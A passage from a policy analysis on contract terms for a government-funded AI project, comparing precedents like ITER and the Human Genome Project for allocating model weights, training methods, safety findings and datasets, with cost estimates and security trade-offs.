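| EUV agreement | The firm and the laboratories, for up to five years; then anyone who asks | The firm controls commercial uses; the laboratories control the rest | The firm, if the department approves the foreign partner | The firm, which can serve itself before its rivals |
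| Human Genome Project | Everyone, within 24 hours | Nobody in practice, though the firm might patent the method | Anyone | Anyone |
| Defence consortia | The firm and the agency; other members see nothing | The firm owns what it makes, and the agency gets the rights it negotiated | The firm, within export law and the contract | The firm, except for the agency's records |
| ITER | Every member, subject to export law and confidentiality | The firm, if its government's contract allows | Members can demand licences, but export law can block the files | The firm; other members' companies can demand a paid licence |
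| Genesis Mission | The firm and the laboratory; general test scores are public | Whoever develops a result, or both jointly | Foreign-owned firms need approval until two years after the project; firms tied to countries of concern always do | The firm or the laboratory, depending on the deployment licence |

### Where the terms break down

Under ITER's terms, every member would get a free, irrevocable licence to use the new weights in public research on grid security. Such a licence works tolerably for a patented sensor, because a member still has to build the sensor and the owner may notice unlicensed copies on the market. But a member that receives the weights can run the model the same day, for any purpose, where the owner can't see it, so the limit to public research would depend on the member's honesty. A member that withdrew would keep the licence, and even if the licence ended, the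 member would still have the weights.

If export law stopped a government from sending the weights, the licence would be worth very little. Anyone can read a patent, but a member cannot use weights without a copy of them or access to a server that runs them. The treaty's rule on trade secrets, which lets a supplier sell a finished part instead of sharing the secret, is closer to a workable answer. For a model, the equivalent would be to keep the weights in the home country and answer other members' queries.

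The Human Genome Project's 24-hour rule would not work for the substation test. Raw DNA sequence rarely contains instructions for causing harm, but the test result includes working ones. Utilities often have to wait for a planned shutdown to update their equipment. If the firm published everything within a day, anyone with a comparable model could try the instructions before utilities had made those updates.

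Under atomic secrecy, if only cleared project staff could read the test result, the people responsible for the safety of the firm's commercial models might never hear of it. Those models come from the same base model as the one tested, so they may be able to break into substations too.

The Genesis terms also leave some room for delay. The Department of Energy's data use template allows the partners to publish benchmark results after both have reviewed them, but it sets no deadline for the review. A firm that sells products built on the same base model has a reason to review slowly.

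Genesis partners can also choose to own the new weights jointly. Like the laboratory in the solvent example, the agency could then be unable to run a model it half owned. The template makes the licence to the firm's base model revocable, whereas Fusion for Energy (2022) requires ITER contractors to grant it an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to their background IP.

Suppose the partners also adopted Fusion for Energy's rule that neither joint owner may license a result alone. The agency could stop the firm from licensing the model to customers, and the firm could stop the agency from running it. The firm would suffer less from this deadlock, because it could train a replacement from its own base model using the new method. The partners would also have to decide when a retrained model stops being the one they share. If the firm trained the joint weights further on its customers' data, nobody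 could later separate the public part of the model from the private part.

### What a head start is worth

The new method cuts the firm's $10 billion annual training bill by 30 per cent, or $3 billion. If the contract lets the firm keep the method to itself for two years, the period for which SEMATECH first reserved its knowledge for members, the head start is worth about $6 billion before discounting. That is more than the agency pays for the whole project, and 120 times the $50 million the firm would receive from a fee of 1 per cent, roughly the rate Sandia's operator earns.

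A training bill of $10 billion is realistic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI companies, cites reporting that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026.

The $6 billion is close to an upper limit, and it falls quickly under less generous assumptions:

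| Assumption | Value over two years |
|---|---|
| The method cuts all training costs, and no rival finds it | $6 billion |
| The same, discounted at 10 per cent a year | $5.2 billion |
| Rivals find the method after six months | $1.5 billion |
| The method cuts only the cost of final training runs, a tenth of the total | $0.6 billion |

The last row matters because most research computing goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that a company never releases. Epoch AI estimated that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 went to the final runs behind its released models. But even $0.6 billion is 12 times a 1 per cent fee.

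The firm would save the same $3 billion a year even if every rival had the method too. But competition would then probably force it to pass much of the saving on to customers, so the head start mainly protects its profit. The firm therefore has a reason to accept a low fee, or none, to win the contract. If an AI firm offered to work for a fee of one dollar, as DuPont did, the agency should ask what the firm expects to gain from the project.

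The method alone probably would not make the firm the industry's leader. A 30 per cent saving lets it train as if it had 1.43 times as much computing power. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It attributed 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to the amount of computing used to train them, which had grown about 5,000-fold. Some companies had private advantages, but these mattered most for smaller, cheaper models. The method might therefore be most valuable for the cheap models that the firm sells in large numbers.

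Secrecy can still slow competitors down. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that a leading company may keep its efficiency gains from spreading, but argues that smaller developers will eventually catch up if the field shares some of its progress.

### How AI results differ from older ones

DuPont learned about plutonium reactors from government-funded scientists, and Intel paid for EUV research that the national laboratories had already begun. The AI firm, by contrast, already has the base model, the engineers and most of the know-how, much of it unpublished. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that companies increasingly keep new methods to themselves for commercial reasons, and that security for methods is probably more neglected than security for weights. The agency can offer money, computing power and its records, but a firm that dislikes the terms can keep building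 models without any of these.

Methods are also harder to guard than weights. A company can keep weights on a few secure servers, but a method exists in code, documents, messages and people's memories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with 20 experts, lists 44 ways for an outsider to obtain a method. Some of the most important ideas in AI are short enough for an engineer to give away in casual conversation. A thief can use stolen weights at once but needs computers and engineers to apply a stolen method, which can then improve every model the thief builds afterwards.

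If the ten departing engineers' new company spends $100 million a year on training, the method would save it $30 million a year. A rival that spends $10 billion would save $3 billion. The engineers could therefore make far more by selling their company to a large rival than by using the method themselves.

Such moves are common. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the movement of key people between AI companies as a way knowledge spreads. It traces the intellectual lineage of nearly every important frontier model through OpenAI, which had recruited heavily from Google Brain. Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law may protect specific information, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that they do not stop general expertise from spreading as researchers change jobs.

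Companies are increasingly suing over trade secrets anyway, partly because other IP law gives AI technology little protection, according to lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk's *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* describes disputes in which employees allegedly took secrets about models in their last days before joining a competitor. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, alleging that one had kept a company laptop and downloaded dozens of confidential hardware files, according to The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (2026). Apple later said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. These are allegations,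 and Apple's case concerns hardware. Downloads also leave a record, which wouldn't exist if an engineer simply remembered how the 30 per cent method works.

The older terms would do little about the ten engineers. ITER's annex covers only documented know-how. The Department of Energy's Genesis templates require the firm to list its project staff every year, but appear to set no rules for people who leave. Atomic secrecy would bind the engineers for as long as the method stayed secret and might keep them from doing the work they know best.

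The agency can let many people use the model over the internet without giving any of them a copy, because the weights can stay on a guarded server. That option did not exist for EUV mirrors, since a company that wanted to make one needed the design.

AI results also become outdated much faster than reactor designs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, progress across the field matches the new method's 30 per cent saving in computing about every four months. Rivals could match the new weights with an eighth of the original computing after two years, and with less than a hundredth after five. Mertens and colleagues found a similar pace more recently, with a 7.5-fold improvement between early 2023 and late 2024.

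The five-year protection in US laboratory agreements would thus cover almost the whole commercial life of the weights. But a time limit based on commercial value will not suit results that stay dangerous for longer. Five years might be too short for the substation test results, which stay dangerous until utilities have repaired their equipment.

### Terms for the weights

These differences are a reason to write separate terms for weights, methods, safety findings and data. But the four overlap. The new weights may reveal part of the training method and contain fragments of the dataset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to match security measures to types of method because the same idea can exist as code, as a document and in someone's memory. Their reasoning is convincing for security, so the agency should protect each server or office to the level that its most sensitive contents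 need. It is weaker for ownership and sale, because a contract can easily treat the weights and the method differently.

The agency could require hosted access for the weights, so that the model would run only on servers the agency had approved. Utilities and the firm's customers could send it queries, but nobody could take a copy without permission. The server operator would keep logs and cut off suspicious users.

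A determined customer could still copy much of the model's ability by distillation. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies, but that several other factors, including their own innovations, matter at least as much. She also warned that American companies are vulnerable to insiders and computer intrusions. Courts have not explicitly decided whether distillation breaks federal trade secret law, according to a lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. The contract should therefore ban it expressly. Hosted access would still be worth having, because distillation takes time and many queries, unlike copying a weight file.

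Hosted access also limits what outside scientists can learn, since they cannot examine or modify the weights. The Department of Energy (2026), by contrast, plans to release a new family of Genesis science models with open weights, and is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with the company Arcee. Open release makes sense for a model that helps scientists find new materials, but it would be reckless for one that can hack into electrical substations.

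If the firm owns the servers, the agency also needs a continuity right, which lets it keep running the finished model if the firm goes bankrupt, changes owners or withdraws the base model. An independent custodian could hold an encrypted copy of everything needed to run the model and release it to the agency only after an event listed in the contract.

Many firms would resist this more than any other term. The custodian's copy would give thieves a second target. Once the government had the weights, it could also retrain the model for uses the firm had refused to allow, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests this is a realistic fear. A narrower right would meet most of the objection by letting the agency run the model for its original purpose for up to two years while it found a replacement, but not retrain it for other work. The agency would rarely need the old model for longer,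 because models become outdated so quickly.

### Terms for the method

The agency could give the firm a shorter head start on the method, perhaps six or 12 months. After that, the firm would have to license the method to vetted American companies at a modest royalty. Each month of exclusive use is worth up to $250 million to the firm, so the agency could ask bidders to compete on how short a head start they would accept. It might also be able to pay a lower fee if it allowed a longer head start.

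However, a firm that must share what it discovers on the project has a reason to make its discoveries elsewhere. An engineer who thought of the method during the project could mention it to a colleague on the commercial side, who would develop it there. The firm would call the method background IP and would not have to share it. ITER's contractors have a similar incentive to describe new work as old know-how.

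An AI contract could borrow Fusion for Energy's 24-month presumption that related patent applications came from the project, and extend it to unpatented methods. The firm would then need dated records to prove that its commercial team had found the method independently. The agency, or an auditor the firm trusted, would also have to see some of the firm's commercial training logs, not just the project logs that the Department of Energy's template requires. The firm would probably want a higher fee or a longer head start in return for this intrusion.

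A barrier between the public and commercial teams would make it easier to establish where a method came from. The public team would have its own offices, code and managers, and engineers would wait several months before moving between the teams. Sandia's operator is similarly a separate company with no other business. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this kind of compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting methods. They also warn that its strictest forms, with isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel and communication, would change how a company works.

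The agency is hiring the firm for its best engineers, and a barrier would make them choose between the public project and the firm's commercial team. Some would choose the commercial team because they could work on newer models there. A waiting period would also set them back more than it would a laboratory engineer, since their field can change greatly within a few months. The barrier is probably justified for the dataset and the new weights, which could do lasting harm if the wrong people obtained them. It is harder to justify for a method that rivals may soon discover anyway.

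No barrier inside the firm would stop the ten engineers from leaving, and California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most non-compete agreements. The agency could offer their new company a licence to the method when the head start ends, on the same terms as everyone else. A company that can soon get the method legally has less reason to use it secretly. The engineers already know how to apply the method and would be months ahead of other firms, which could fairly complain. But they would have that advantage without a licence too, and a licence would at least let the agency set conditions on resale and foreign investment, though these would work only if somebody monitored compliance.

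### Terms for the safety finding and the dataset

For the substation test, the agency could keep the Human Genome Project's 24-hour deadline but change who receives the result. The firm would report the result to the agency within a day and share it with the staff responsible for the safety of its commercial models. The agency would then warn the equipment's manufacturer, utilities and other developers of comparable models. The public would get a summary once utilities had made repairs, or after a fixed period. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, though power equipment may take longer. Neither the agency nor the firm could treat the existence of the danger as a trade secret, but the instructions that produced the break-in would stay restricted.

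A reporting duty could discourage the firm from looking for problems, because running fewer tests would leave it with less to report, and each report could damage sales of its other models. The agency could reduce that incentive by agreeing on a set of tests before work starts and paying outsiders to run them. The agency also has a conflict of interest, because another part of the government might want to keep the flaw secret and use it against a foreign power's grid. The deadline for warning utilities should therefore bind the agency too.

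The dataset is simpler to allocate, because the agency supplied the records and paid for the curation. The agency could own the dataset, keep it on its own computers and forbid the firm to train commercial models on it. The firm's engineers would still learn which kinds of record were most useful, and could use this general knowledge elsewhere.

But the new weights may have memorised some of the records. NIH's rule for genomic data, which treats such a model as if it were the data, would stop the firm from selling the grid model and might discourage it from bidding. The agency could instead have outside testers try to extract records from the model before any sale. Even if they failed, someone might still succeed later, so testing alone is too weak a safeguard for records of unrepaired flaws. The firm could train two versions, one with those records for the agency and one without them for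 customers. Training twice would cost more, though the new method would cut the extra cost by 30 per cent.
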